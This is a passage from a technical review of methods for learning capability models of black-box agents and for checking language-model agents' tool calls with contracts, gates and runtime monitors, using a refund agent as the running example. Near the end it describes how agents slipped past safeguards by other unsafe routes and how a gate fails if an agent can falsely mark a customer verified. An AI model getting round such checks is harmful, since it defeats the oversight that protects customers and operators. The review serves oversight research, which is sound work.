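*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a robot that has to keep its own model up to date. The model may become outdated because a spill blocks a warehouse corridor, or because a slippery gripper starts to drop one box in ten. When an outcome conflicts with the model, the robot marks the affected parts and plans experiments to relearn them. It needed far less experience than standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error, and did almost as well as a system that was given every change in advance. But the robot learns only what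 its current task requires, so nothing would prompt it to check a safeguard that doesn't interfere with that task.

An overseer can close the most important gaps by manually adding the lines that protect money or personal data to the list of doubtful places after every update, regardless of what is in the log. Doing this for the verification requirement adds two queries.

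## From single actions to capabilities of black-box systems (2022–2025)

An action model of a computer game describes what each key does, but not whether the program playing it can win. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021; final version 2022) therefore distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities.

Their example is a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The actions are keystrokes. For instance, pressing W moves Link up one cell if he is facing up and the cell is free. Otherwise, it either turns him or does nothing. A capability is a result that the agent can bring about through its own planning or policy, such as defeating the monster. A program that presses keys at random and one that plans ahead have the same actions,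 but only the planner can defeat the monster reliably. A software update can also add or remove capabilities without changing the keys.

The refund agent's actions are its tool calls. To test a capability, an overseer gives the agent a result to achieve and lets it choose which calls to make. The outcome depends on both what the tools permit and what the agent decides to do.

### Discovering capabilities from behaviour

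The 2022 algorithm needs the agent, a simulator and the user's vocabulary, but no list of capabilities. The developer can keep the agent's software secret. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 dissertation on this line of research, justifies these limited requirements on the grounds that manufacturers might not support an assessment that places complex demands on their systems.

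The algorithm gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a state to reach, and records the states the agent passes through. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary. The game's states include every detail on the screen, so several in a row often translate into the same description, and the algorithm drops the repeats. It treats every remaining change as a candidate capability. For example, if the monster Ganon is alive next to Link in one description and gone in the next, the agent can remove the monster. The algorithm then replaces Link, Ganon and the cells with variables and merges candidates that have the same form.

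The vocabulary therefore determines how coarse the capabilities are. If the overseer of the refund agent uses the predicates "verified", "refunded" and "closed", each tool call changes one of them, and the capabilities look just like the actions. If the only predicate is "case resolved", the algorithm finds only one capability, that of resolving a case.

One observed change shows what a capability can do but not what it requires. To find the preconditions and any missing effects, the algorithm uses a planner to design tests, as the agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) does. The resulting plan is a sequence of capabilities, which the agent wouldn't understand as instructions. The algorithm therefore turns the plan into a series of waypoints, which are states the agent should pass through, and converts each waypoint into a state of the game. It then poses state-reachability queries:

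⟨*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub>⟩ → yes or no.

The agent starts in *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and tries to reach *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> by any means. Suppose the algorithm is testing whether the capability that removes the monster requires the monster to be alive or dead. It starts the game with a living monster and asks the agent to reach the same state without the monster. If the agent succeeds, the algorithm discards the candidate that requires the monster to be dead already.

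A suitable query for the refund agent starts with an unverified customer who has paid, and its target is a state in which this customer has the refund and is still unverified. The careless agent can reach that state, but the careful agent does not, because it either refuses the refund or verifies the customer first.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

The vocabulary for the Zelda game doesn't include the direction Link is facing, although he can only strike the monster when facing it. This omission does no harm because Link can always turn around. Verma and colleagues call the general condition local connectivity. Let *f*(*x*) be the description of a game state *x* in the user's vocabulary. Local connectivity means that

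if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), then some sequence of actions leads from *x* to *y*.

The condition fails for the refund agent if the company refunds only recent orders and the vocabulary has no predicate for an order's age. A recent order and an old one then have the same description, but no action can make an old order recent. A model learned from recent orders would wrongly predict that the agent can refund old ones.

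The theorems assume local connectivity, a fully visible state, actions that always have the same outcome, and an agent that doesn't change and whose capabilities can be expressed in the vocabulary. Under these conditions, the learned model accounts for every recorded trace. It is also as specific as the evidence allows, because adding any precondition or effect would contradict a trace that some agent compatible with the data could produce. Every capability in the model is realizable, meaning that whenever its preconditions hold, some sequence of actions produces its effects. If the algorithm keeps receiving random traces in which every capability has some chance of appearing, the probability that it discovers every capability approaches 1.

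Realizability guarantees that a suitable sequence of actions exists, but not that the agent would choose it. An agent that searches through all possibilities would find and choose such a sequence. But a scripted agent that never makes Link turn around can fail in a state where the model predicts success.

Discovery also depends on what the agent did in the recorded traces. The queries complete the descriptions of capabilities that appeared there, but a finite set of traces may not include every capability. If the refund agent could reopen closed cases but never had a reason to in its tasks, reopening would be missing from the model.

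### Four games and a user study

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on Zelda and three other games. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to reach a piece of cheese, and in Snowman, the player assembles a snowman from three parts. One group of agents followed hand-written scripts and the other used A\*, a standard search algorithm, so none had learned its behaviour. For each game and grid size, the trace came from the agent's solution to one randomly generated game.

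The scripted agents needed more queries than the A\* agents in almost all cases, because the requested waypoints often didn't fit their scripts. But each query took less time, because scripted agents respond immediately while A\* agents have to search. The number of queries grew with grid size for both groups.

To test whether the descriptions help people, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half read descriptions of the keystrokes in the Zelda game, and the other half read descriptions of six learned capabilities. According to the description of defeating the monster, the player has to be next to a living monster, and afterwards the monster is dead and its cell is empty. Participants first picked a short name for each description from a list. They then answered five questions, each showing two pictures of the game and asking which sequence of keystrokes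 or capabilities would lead from one to the other.

The analysis excluded participants who failed a check question, leaving 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered more questions correctly and was significantly faster on all five. Everyone in that group picked the right name for four of the six capabilities. For the other two, 91% identified going to the door and 84% identified picking up the key. Those who got the key capability wrong all chose "break key".

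The capability group's advantage is hardly surprising, because the study partly compared long answers with short ones. In one question, the shortest keystroke option was 13 keys long, while a few capabilities described the same route. The significance tests covered only the time taken, not the number of correct answers. All the descriptions were accurate, and the questions asked how to reach a goal. An overseer more often needs to know what an agent can't do, or what else it will change along the way, and the study didn't test whether the descriptions help with that.

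### Uncertain outcomes: QACE

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) introduced QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation), which learns how likely each outcome of a capability is, such as how likely a robot is to drop a cup instead of picking it up. QACE has to be given the names of the capabilities, which are the commands a user can issue, whereas the 2022 algorithm discovers capabilities itself.

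In their running example, a café robot has the capability to pick up an item. It can do so if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is at the same place as the item. The attempt has three possible outcomes.

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | the robot holds the item |
| 0.2 | the robot loses its charge |
| 0.1 | nothing changes |

A success rate would show that the robot fails in 30% of its attempts. The model also shows that most of these failures leave the robot without power.

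A fixed plan is a poor test for such a robot, because the second step may make no sense after an unexpected first outcome. QACE instead has the agent follow a policy, which determines the next capability from the current state. For example, if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, the robot should pick the item up. If it is holding an item but is not at the dishwasher, it should move there, and once there it should put the item in. Each query consists of a starting state, a policy, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of repetitions.

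A probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible models, and QACE can't eliminate them one by one. It therefore starts with a non-deterministic model, which lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities, and fills the places in this model as AIA does. To find a test, QACE uses a planner for uncertain outcomes, which searches for a policy that will distinguish two candidate models whichever outcomes occur.

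QACE then calculates the probabilities from the runs it has already recorded:

P(outcome) = executions with this outcome / all executions of the capability.

If the vocabulary is right, the non-deterministic model is sound and complete in the sense that Aineto and Scala use. The probabilities converge to the true values as the number of repetitions grows, provided the outcomes are identifiable, meaning that in at least one state an observer can tell from the result which outcome occurred. Suppose one outcome of a refund command sets only "refunded" to true, and another also sets "verified" to true. They look the same if the customer is already verified, so QACE has to count them in runs with unverified customers.

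The convergence theorem doesn't apply to a small number of runs. According to Verma and colleagues, each capability is executed at least 2 × (number of predicates) × (number of repetitions) times. The café robot has five predicates and their experiments used five repetitions, so the minimum is 50. An outcome that occurs once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of never appearing in 50. An overseer would care most about some of these rare outcomes, but the learned model omits any that never appeared in the runs.

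Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents.

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Driving agent, which can get flat tyres | 4 | 2 |
| Café robot | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot, which can destroy boxes | 8 | 4 |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 |
| First-responder robot | 13 | 10 |

They measured accuracy by the variational distance, which is the average difference between the true probabilities and those in the learned model:

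*δ* = (1/|*D*|) Σ |P<sub>true</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *c*) − P<sub>model</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *c*)|.

The sum runs over a set *D* of test transitions, in which capability *c* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The distance was close to zero for all five agents. QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and its models stayed accurate on problems with twice as many.

The baseline was GLIB, a system that learns by setting goals far from the starting state and trying to reach them. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that GLIB-G, one of GLIB's two versions, needed to reach its own best accuracy. QACE was also faster for three of the four agents that GLIB could handle, while GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. The café robot's software wasn't compatible with GLIB.

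None of these agents contained a language model, and QACE's models would not suit an agent that follows its rules only most of the time. Each capability has one list of preconditions, and each precondition either applies or doesn't. If a refund agent forgets to verify one unverified customer in twenty, QACE can record "verified" as a precondition for refunds or leave it out, but it can't record that the agent usually requires it.

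### Intents and conditional effects

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, present PCML (probabilistic capability model learning), an algorithm that discovers an agent's capabilities and learns probabilistic models of them. They also apply it to agents that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

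PCML describes each capability by an intent and a set of rules. The intent is the result that somebody asks the agent to achieve, such as a clean room. Each rule has a condition on the starting state, which can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One rule of a cleaning robot applies if the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger:

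| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | the room is clean and the robot has lost its charge |
| 0.25 | the room is clean and the robot is at the charger |
| 0.25 | the robot has lost its charge, but the room is not clean |

Other rules can describe what happens when the same robot receives the same request in a different situation. This suits an agent that plans for itself, because it may take quite different steps depending on where it starts.

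For the forgetful refund agent, the intent "refunded" would have a rule for unverified customers who have paid. In 95% of cases, "verified" and "refunded" both become true, and in 5% only "refunded" does. The verification requirement thus appears as a usual effect rather than a precondition.

PCML needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, a way to give the agent instructions, and a program that translates states into the vocabulary. It starts with a random walk through the simulator. Whenever a step makes a proposition true or false, PCML adds this change to its list of possible intents, along with the same change for other objects of the same type. It extends the list whenever the agent later causes a new kind of change. While the 2022 algorithm used only changes the agent had made of its own accord, PCML can also instruct the agent to achieve a result it has never produced, as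 long as that result has occurred in the simulator.

In the experiments, each intent was a single proposition or its negation. The framework also allows combinations, which an overseer may need to test whether the agent will break the rule on request. For example, "refunded" is a harmless request on its own, so the overseer would have to ask for "refunded and still unverified".

### An optimistic and a pessimistic model

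After each round of tests, PCML groups together starting states from which the agent's attempts have led to the same set of changes. It turns each group into a rule and calculates the probabilities by counting.

Suppose PCML has asked the forgetful agent for a refund 25 times in each of three states.

| Starting state | Changes in 25 runs |
|---|---|
| paid | verified and refunded: 24; only refunded: 1 |
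| paid, verified | refunded: 25 |
| nothing true | verified: 25 |

These are three groups and therefore three rules. The data don't show what happens if the customer has paid but the case is closed. PCML keeps two models that treat such gaps differently. In the pessimistic model, a rule applies only to states that PCML has seen in its group:

cond<sub>pess</sub>(*G*) = ⋁<sub>*s*∈*G*</sub> *s*.

In the optimistic model, a rule applies to every state that PCML hasn't seen in another group:

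cond<sub>opt</sub>(*G*) = ¬ ⋁<sub>*s*∈*G′*, *G′*≠*G*</sub> *s*.

The pessimistic model has no rule for the closed case, while in the optimistic model all three rules can apply to it. Testing that case would be informative because the models disagree about it.

The grouping can fail when an outcome is rare. If PCML tests the closed case 25 times, there is a 28% chance that the agent never forgets to verify in those runs. PCML then gives the closed case its own rule, under which the agent always verifies, although the agent behaves the same way in open and closed cases. An overseer who read the two rules would wrongly conclude that the agent forgets to verify only when the case is open. It would take 59 runs of the closed case for the chance of at least one such failure to reach 95%.

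### Searching for informative tests

Some disagreements are easy to test, because the simulator can start in the right state. Others require the agent to use several capabilities first. PCML looks for the best sequence with Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible sequences and tries them out within the two learned models, without involving the agent. At each point, it chooses the capability *c* with the highest value of

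*Q*(*s*, *c*) + *κ* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *c*)).

*Q*(*s*, *c*) estimates how strongly the two models will disagree after capability *c* is executed in state *s*. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited the state, and *N*(*s*, *c*) is the number of times it has chosen this capability there. The square-root term is large for capabilities that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising branch. The constant *κ* sets the weight of this term.

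Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E calculates the full probability distribution over states under each model and looks for the largest difference. PCML-S follows individual sampled states. If the agent reaches a state that is possible under only one model, the other model must be wrong, so the search need not go beyond that state. It continues only from states that are possible under both models.

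The result is a policy of up to 20 capabilities, which the agent executes 25 times. PCML adds the recorded changes to its data, updates both models and picks a new starting state, favoring states that have rarely occurred. It stops when 20 queries in a row produce nothing new or when time runs out, and outputs the pessimistic model.

### What PCML guarantees

Both models account for everything PCML has observed, and the pessimistic one allows nothing else. Any other model that accounts for the data lies between the two. If the vocabulary can express the agent's true capability model, some finite set of observations makes the two models identical. They then match the true model if PCML has seen every possible outcome of every capability in every state. With unlimited samples, the probabilities also converge to the true ones.

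An overseer can't use the optimistic model to rule out harm, because PCML may not have seen every outcome. The model is permissive about when an outcome can occur, but it contains only outcomes that PCML has observed at least once, so it is not complete in Aineto and Scala's sense. If the forgetful agent verified every customer during the tests, the two models could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

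### Tests on language-model agents

Three of the systems that Bramblett and colleagues tested used a language model.

| System | What makes the decisions | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid agent | GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI | cross a small grid with two locked doors, a key and lava |
| SayCan robot | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta | arrange four blocks and a cup on a simulated table |
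| Rendered Blocksworld agent | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, a model from Microsoft that also reads images | stack three blocks |
| Overcooked agent | a policy from reinforcement learning | prepare dishes in a kitchen |
| LAO\* agent | a planning algorithm for uncertain outcomes | block stacking, emergency response and other planning domains |

The learned models revealed several behaviours that few users would expect. When PCML gave the MiniGrid agent the goal of reaching the north-west quadrant of the grid, the agent succeeded only 10% of the time. On the way, it tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quadrant 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started in the south-west, close to the key. A benchmark that always started in the north-west would have missed this failure.

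The SayCan robot put the green block on the yellow one in only about 6% of its attempts. In 40% it picked up the entire stack, and in others it took blocks off the stack or knocked the stack over. One cause was its object detector, which often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together. The language model was not the only source of error, which is a good reason to assess the whole agent.

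The LAO\* agent always put block A on block C if C was free, and on block B otherwise. Both choices were equally good, and the agent's tie-breaking happened to favour C.

All three language models are small and far behind the best models of 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The kinds of problems found are more relevant, because an overseer of a stronger agent would also want to know when it takes unnecessary steps and from which starting states it fails at a familiar task.

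### How accurate the models were

These agents have no known true model, so Bramblett and colleagues compared each learned model with a new sample of the agent's behaviour: a thousand episodes, each with 10 to 30 capabilities. The baseline method learned models the same way but chose its tests at random.

PCML-S had a variational distance about 60% lower than the baseline's for the MiniGrid agent, but only about 20% lower for the SayCan robot. The robot's behaviour was so erratic that well-chosen tests revealed little more than random ones. For the Overcooked agent, PCML-E did better than PCML-S, with a distance 60% below the baseline's. In ordinary Blocksworld, random testing needed 19 times as many capability executions to match PCML. With the image-reading Blocksworld agent, PCML learned faster at first but stopped improving once it had found every change the agent could produce.

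The percentages only compare PCML with random testing, so they don't show whether a model is accurate enough to rely on. The evaluation also left out every rule under which the agent never achieved its intent. This makes sense for users who want to know what the agent can do for them, but an overseer would want to know how well the model predicts the damage when an agent fails, for instance if the refund agent can't issue a refund and closes the case instead.

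The tests take a lot of computing. A single query can involve up to 500 capability executions, and a language-model agent may call its model several times during each one. Bramblett and colleagues allowed 12 hours per run for the MiniGrid agent and two days for the SayCan robot. Both settings have far fewer relevant states than a company's customer database.

The models of different objects can't share data either. An earlier version of PCML learned lifted models, which treat all objects of a type alike, but their predictions were poor. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not from others, although the connections between the quadrants were equivalent. If a language-model agent treats two customers differently and nothing in the vocabulary explains the difference, a lifted model won't show it, while learning a model without variables requires separate tests for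 every customer.

The conditions can also become hard to read. The pessimistic model builds each condition from complete descriptions of states. The refund agent's four propositions allow at most 16 such descriptions, but 30 propositions allow more than a billion. PCML stores the conditions compactly as decision diagrams, which helps the computer more than a human reader. Bramblett and colleagues did not test the models with users, and the 2022 study used much simpler descriptions.

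### The route and the reason

When PCML lets an agent work until it finishes, as it did with the MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked agents, it records only the first and last state of each attempt. An agent that issues a refund before verifying the customer therefore gets the same entry as one that correctly verifies the customer first. The overseer can distinguish the two by stopping the agent after its first visible change, a limit that PCML supports, or by adding a predicate such as "received a refund while unverified".

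PCML also needs a reliable translation into the vocabulary, because it treats every reported change as real. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) addresses conditional effects with noisy observations, but its method learns models of single actions, not capabilities.

Even a perfect record of the agent's behaviour does not show why it did one thing and not another. The LAO\* agent never put block A on B while C was free, although nothing prevented it. Bramblett and colleagues consider distinguishing such preferences from real limits an open problem. The refund agent might never pay an unverified customer because the payment system blocks it, or because it chooses to verify first. If the overseer only requests "refunded", the learned model is the same in both cases. If the overseer requests "refunded and still unverified"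 and the agent complies, verification was a preference. If the agent fails, verification may still be a preference, and the overseer has to send the same request directly to the payment system to find out.

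## Action models for the tools of language-model agents (2023–2026)

A payment system that blocks refunds to unverified customers does so no matter which agent uses it. The system's documentation may already state this rule, and since 2023 researchers have used language models to turn such text into action models.

### Drafting PDDL from text

In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had a language model draft PDDL actions from plain-language descriptions. They fed the results of syntax checks back to the model and also used human feedback. An earlier method required a complete PDDL domain in the prompt and used the language model only to translate the individual problem.

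A draft can be correct PDDL and still have the wrong meaning. Text2World, a 2025 benchmark, checks the syntax of drafted models, tests whether a planner can solve problems with them and compares them with a reference, but it doesn't execute the plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL kept the meaning of the original text.

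*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write PDDL much as a coding agent writes software. The model receives a short description of the domain and the problem, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. It can edit PDDL files, run a syntax checker and start a planner, and it chooses what to do next. Once the planner finds a plan, a separate call to the language model compares it with the original description and flags steps that the description rules out.

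PDDLCoder was tested on 106 problems from four domains, with a program executing each plan in a simulated environment. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 74.5% when the same model planned directly, without PDDL. PDDLCoder did much worse with some other models, solving 61% of the problems with Gemma 4 31b and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely produced valid syntax.

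The comparison with the original text was important. Without it, 101 of the 106 drafts passed the syntax check and yielded a plan, but 28 of those plans failed. In a domain about coloured rings on pegs, for example, plans often moved a ring from under another because the draft lacked a precondition.

Even the 89.6% figure measures only whether the drafts produce working plans, and one plan per problem is enough. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the drafts are equivalent to the reference models. A draft for the refund agent that lacked the ban on double refunds would pass the test, because a plan needs only one refund. An overseer who wants to know what else the agent could do would have to check the draft line by line.

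### Learning tool contracts

Developers describe each tool to a language-model agent with a schema that gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs. This is enough for the agent to form a valid call. A tool contract adds the tool's preconditions and effects. For example, the schema of a refund tool might list a customer number and an amount as inputs. Its contract would add the preconditions that the customer has paid and has not already received a refund, and the effect that the customer has been refunded.

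Large companies may have hundreds of tools, and the tools keep changing. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, therefore had language models infer the contracts. They write a contract as

*c* = (*R*, *E*, *ρ*, *k*),

where *R* is the set of facts the tool requires, *E* is the set of facts it produces, *ρ* is a risk label and *k* is an optional estimate of the cost. Both sets contain only positive facts from a fixed vocabulary, so the refund contract cannot include "not refunded". A predicate such as "unrefunded" wouldn't help either, because the refund would have to delete it and *E* has no deletions.

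A language model proposes a contract for a tool from evidence that can include the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and traces. A program translates the contract into the fixed vocabulary and rejects anything that doesn't fit. Traces helped mainly with the effects, because the experiments used mostly successful calls.

Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew. The tools handle calendars, email and files, and include near-duplicates and other distractors. The table gives averages over several language models. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is best.

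| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Correct risk labels | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name, description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| Name, description, schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| Name, description, schema, documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

The schema is almost enough to find the preconditions, probably because many of them are inputs, such as the identifier of the event that a calendar tool should change. However, the rule that a customer must have proved their identity isn't an input to the refund tool, and it may appear only in the company's policy, which is not part of the evidence.

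The effects were harder to infer. Several models inferred from the text that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool in the benchmark needs the identifier of one event. Traces show which facts actually appear. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched exactly.

Babu and Iyer then used these contracts to decide which tools an agent sees. At each step, a program compares the contracts with the current state and the goal, then shows the agent only the tools it needs next. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and 3.5 Haiku) and two Amazon Nova models (2 Pro and 2 Lite) attempted 102 tasks.

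| How the program chose the tools | Tools shown per step | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Correct contracts | 1 | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Learned contracts | 1 | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The learned contracts did almost as well as the correct ones, although nearly a quarter of them differed from the reference. Most of these differences evidently didn't matter for the tasks. They could still matter to an overseer, who also has to consider calls outside the usual workflow.

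The set-up favoured the method because the tools only simulated their results and the traces came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. An agent that sees one tool at a time also has little to decide, so the high success rate reflects the selection program more than the agent's judgement. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, such as those that send, delete or share data.

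### Agents that break rules they have read

A developer could give the agent the contracts and trust it to respect them. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with four older models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, ranging from stacking blocks to assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten had no solution. The models saw only a plain-language version of each task, which included the requirements and effects of every action. A validator then checked each action against the hidden PDDL model.

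In 1,200 of the 1,800 episodes, the model had to write a complete plan in advance. The researchers compared six prompting strategies, such as asking for the plan directly, having the model reason step by step first, or having it criticise and revise its own draft. In the other 600 episodes, the model acted as an agent under one of three architectures. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a memory for lessons from malformed calls, and Critic adds a second call to the same model to review each proposed action. The agents could look up the current state at any time, but an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the episode.

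| | Complete plan in advance | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% (GPT-4o, reasoning first) | 40.0% (GPT-4o, ReAct) |
| Solvable tasks with a violated precondition | 46–64%, depending on the strategy | 66–68%, depending on the architecture |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

Violated preconditions were the most common reason for failure, accounting for 89% of the failed plans and 84% of the failed agent runs on solvable tasks. Plans that could be executed but missed the goal were much rarer.

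Acting step by step should have been no harder than planning in advance, because an agent could have retrieved the full description with four calls, worked out a complete plan and then executed it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents instead committed to single actions too confidently. Only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh look at the state, although the instructions advised agents to look when unsure. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never looked at the state. The critic didn't help, because it saw the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state itself.

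The researchers deliberately chose models that were not trained for long reasoning, and they ran each configuration only once. No difference between prompting strategies or between architectures was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The failure rates apply to these four models and are weak evidence about stronger ones. A validator can still check any agent's actions in the same way if someone has written the action model.

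### Refusing a call

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a program, rather than the model, to catch actions whose preconditions don't hold. If a tool has a contract, a simple program can test the tool's preconditions before each call and, if one fails, block the call and return the reason to the agent.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) writes each tool's contract as a triple {*P*} *t* {*Q*} and keeps a record of confirmed facts. Tool *t* may run only if the precondition *P* holds in this record. Its result enters the record only if it satisfies the postcondition *Q*, which might require, for example, that a search return at least one item.

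On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real services, ToolGate blocked 17.6% of calls for failing their preconditions and rejected the results of another 11.8%. Most of the blocked calls contained invented values or had the wrong format. Only 4.1% of all calls skipped a step they depended on, the kind of error an agent makes when it refunds a customer without verifying them first. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without the precondition check and 46.2% without the result check.

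Rejecting a result is risky when the tool has already changed something. Suppose a refund goes through but the confirmation lacks an expected field. ToolGate would discard the result, leave "refunded" false in its record and try another suitable tool, which could pay the customer again.

Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *SOTERIA*, aborts the run in this situation, because a violated postcondition means that the contract itself is unreliable. It also supports rules about the order of calls, which suit conditions that appear only in a company's policy. In Soteria's notation, the verification rule could be written as

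∀*c*: refund. ∃*c′*: verify. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.customer = *c*.customer ∧ *c′*.result = true.

This requires that before every refund *c*, there was a verification *c′* of the same customer, and that it succeeded.

The systems also differ in where their contracts come from. Contract2Tool uses contracts that a language model writes and only automatic checks review, while Liu and colleagues extracted structured descriptions from the tools' documentation. For Soteria, a language model drafted the contracts and rules, and the researchers then went through each policy clause by clause, correcting errors and adding what was missing. This took a few hours per benchmark and resulted in 24 to 41 formulas for each. Such a review is worth a few hours of an overseer's time because it can catch a rule that the language model has overlooked.

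Before acting, an agent in Soteria writes a plan, and an automated verifier checks the plan against the rules. During execution, a monitor checks every call. In tests with four models on 207 tasks, He and colleagues counted no violations. This was to be expected, because the monitor enforced the same rules they used to count violations, and they had corrected some of these rules while auditing the results.

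Their comparison of partial versions is more informative. Agents with a plan verifier but no monitor still broke the airline's rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash across 50 tasks. Some plans had passed only part of the verification, and an agent can also depart from a correct plan, so its tool calls need to be checked as well.

The plans helped agents finish their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative method. The average cost per task was $0.80, compared with $0.32 without safeguards. Weaker models still failed many tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini solved only 35.1% of the retail tasks.

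### A gate on write actions

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested a single precondition on its own, that an agent must verify the customer's identity before any write action, meaning a call that changes data. The agents worked on 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, from an extension of τ-bench. If an agent tried to write before verifying, a program withheld the call and asked for verification. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

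| Set-up | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Gate between phases | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on write calls | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

None of the 467 write calls counted in the last row came before verification. Any working gate would guarantee this, so the more interesting finding is that the pass rate didn't fall. It rose from 0.462 to 0.490, which is within the range of chance.

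A similar idea, the gate between phases, can fail. This agent moved through fixed phases such as verification, planning and execution, and a program sent it back if it reached execution without a verified customer. But the program sometimes misidentified the current phase, and a write call in the wrong phase went through unchecked. The phases also limited which tools the agent could use, which may partly explain the low pass rate.

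DeepSeek-v4-Pro had little room for improvement, because 4.3% is only four tasks. Each task ran once, and the prompt already contained the documents the agent needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unauthorised writes in 41.7% of tasks, but Lim and colleagues did not test the gate on write calls with that model. Written instructions about procedures reduced its rate of unauthorised writes to 15.6%, but its pass rate also fell from 0.250 to 0.156.

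The violation rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With Qwen3.5-Flash as the agent, the rate was 32.0% when GPT-4o-mini played the customer and 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured with simulated customers will hold for real ones, but a gate on the call works the same way for any customer.

Precondition checks can also help robots. In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 250 lines of rules for household tasks. For example, a robot must open the fridge before taking something out. In a simulator, blocking actions that broke these rules raised the share of successful steps by up to 11 percentage points.

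In one study on τ-bench, safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues, who describe the study in their survey, caution that this finding rests on a single study.

The outcome may depend on what an agent can do after a refusal. Lim and colleagues' gate requires a verification, which the agent can usually carry out. If a customer has never paid, no further step can make the refund permissible, so the agent has to recognise this and decline. The four models in the test with hidden PDDL recognised fewer than one in ten of the unsolvable tasks as unsolvable.

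### What a permitted call can still do

A contract describes a tool rather than the agent using it, so the careful and the careless refund agent, which use the same tools, have identical contracts. A gate that enforces verification lets an overseer rule out refunds to unverified customers for both agents, but only if the facts it checks are reliable. If an agent can mark a customer as verified without a proper identity check, the gate will allow the refund.

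A permitted call can also serve the wrong purpose. Suppose a verified customer has paid for an order, received it and wants to keep it, but talks the agent into a refund. All the preconditions of the refund hold, so the gate allows the payment. The company could add a precondition that the customer has returned the goods, but somebody has to think of each condition in advance.

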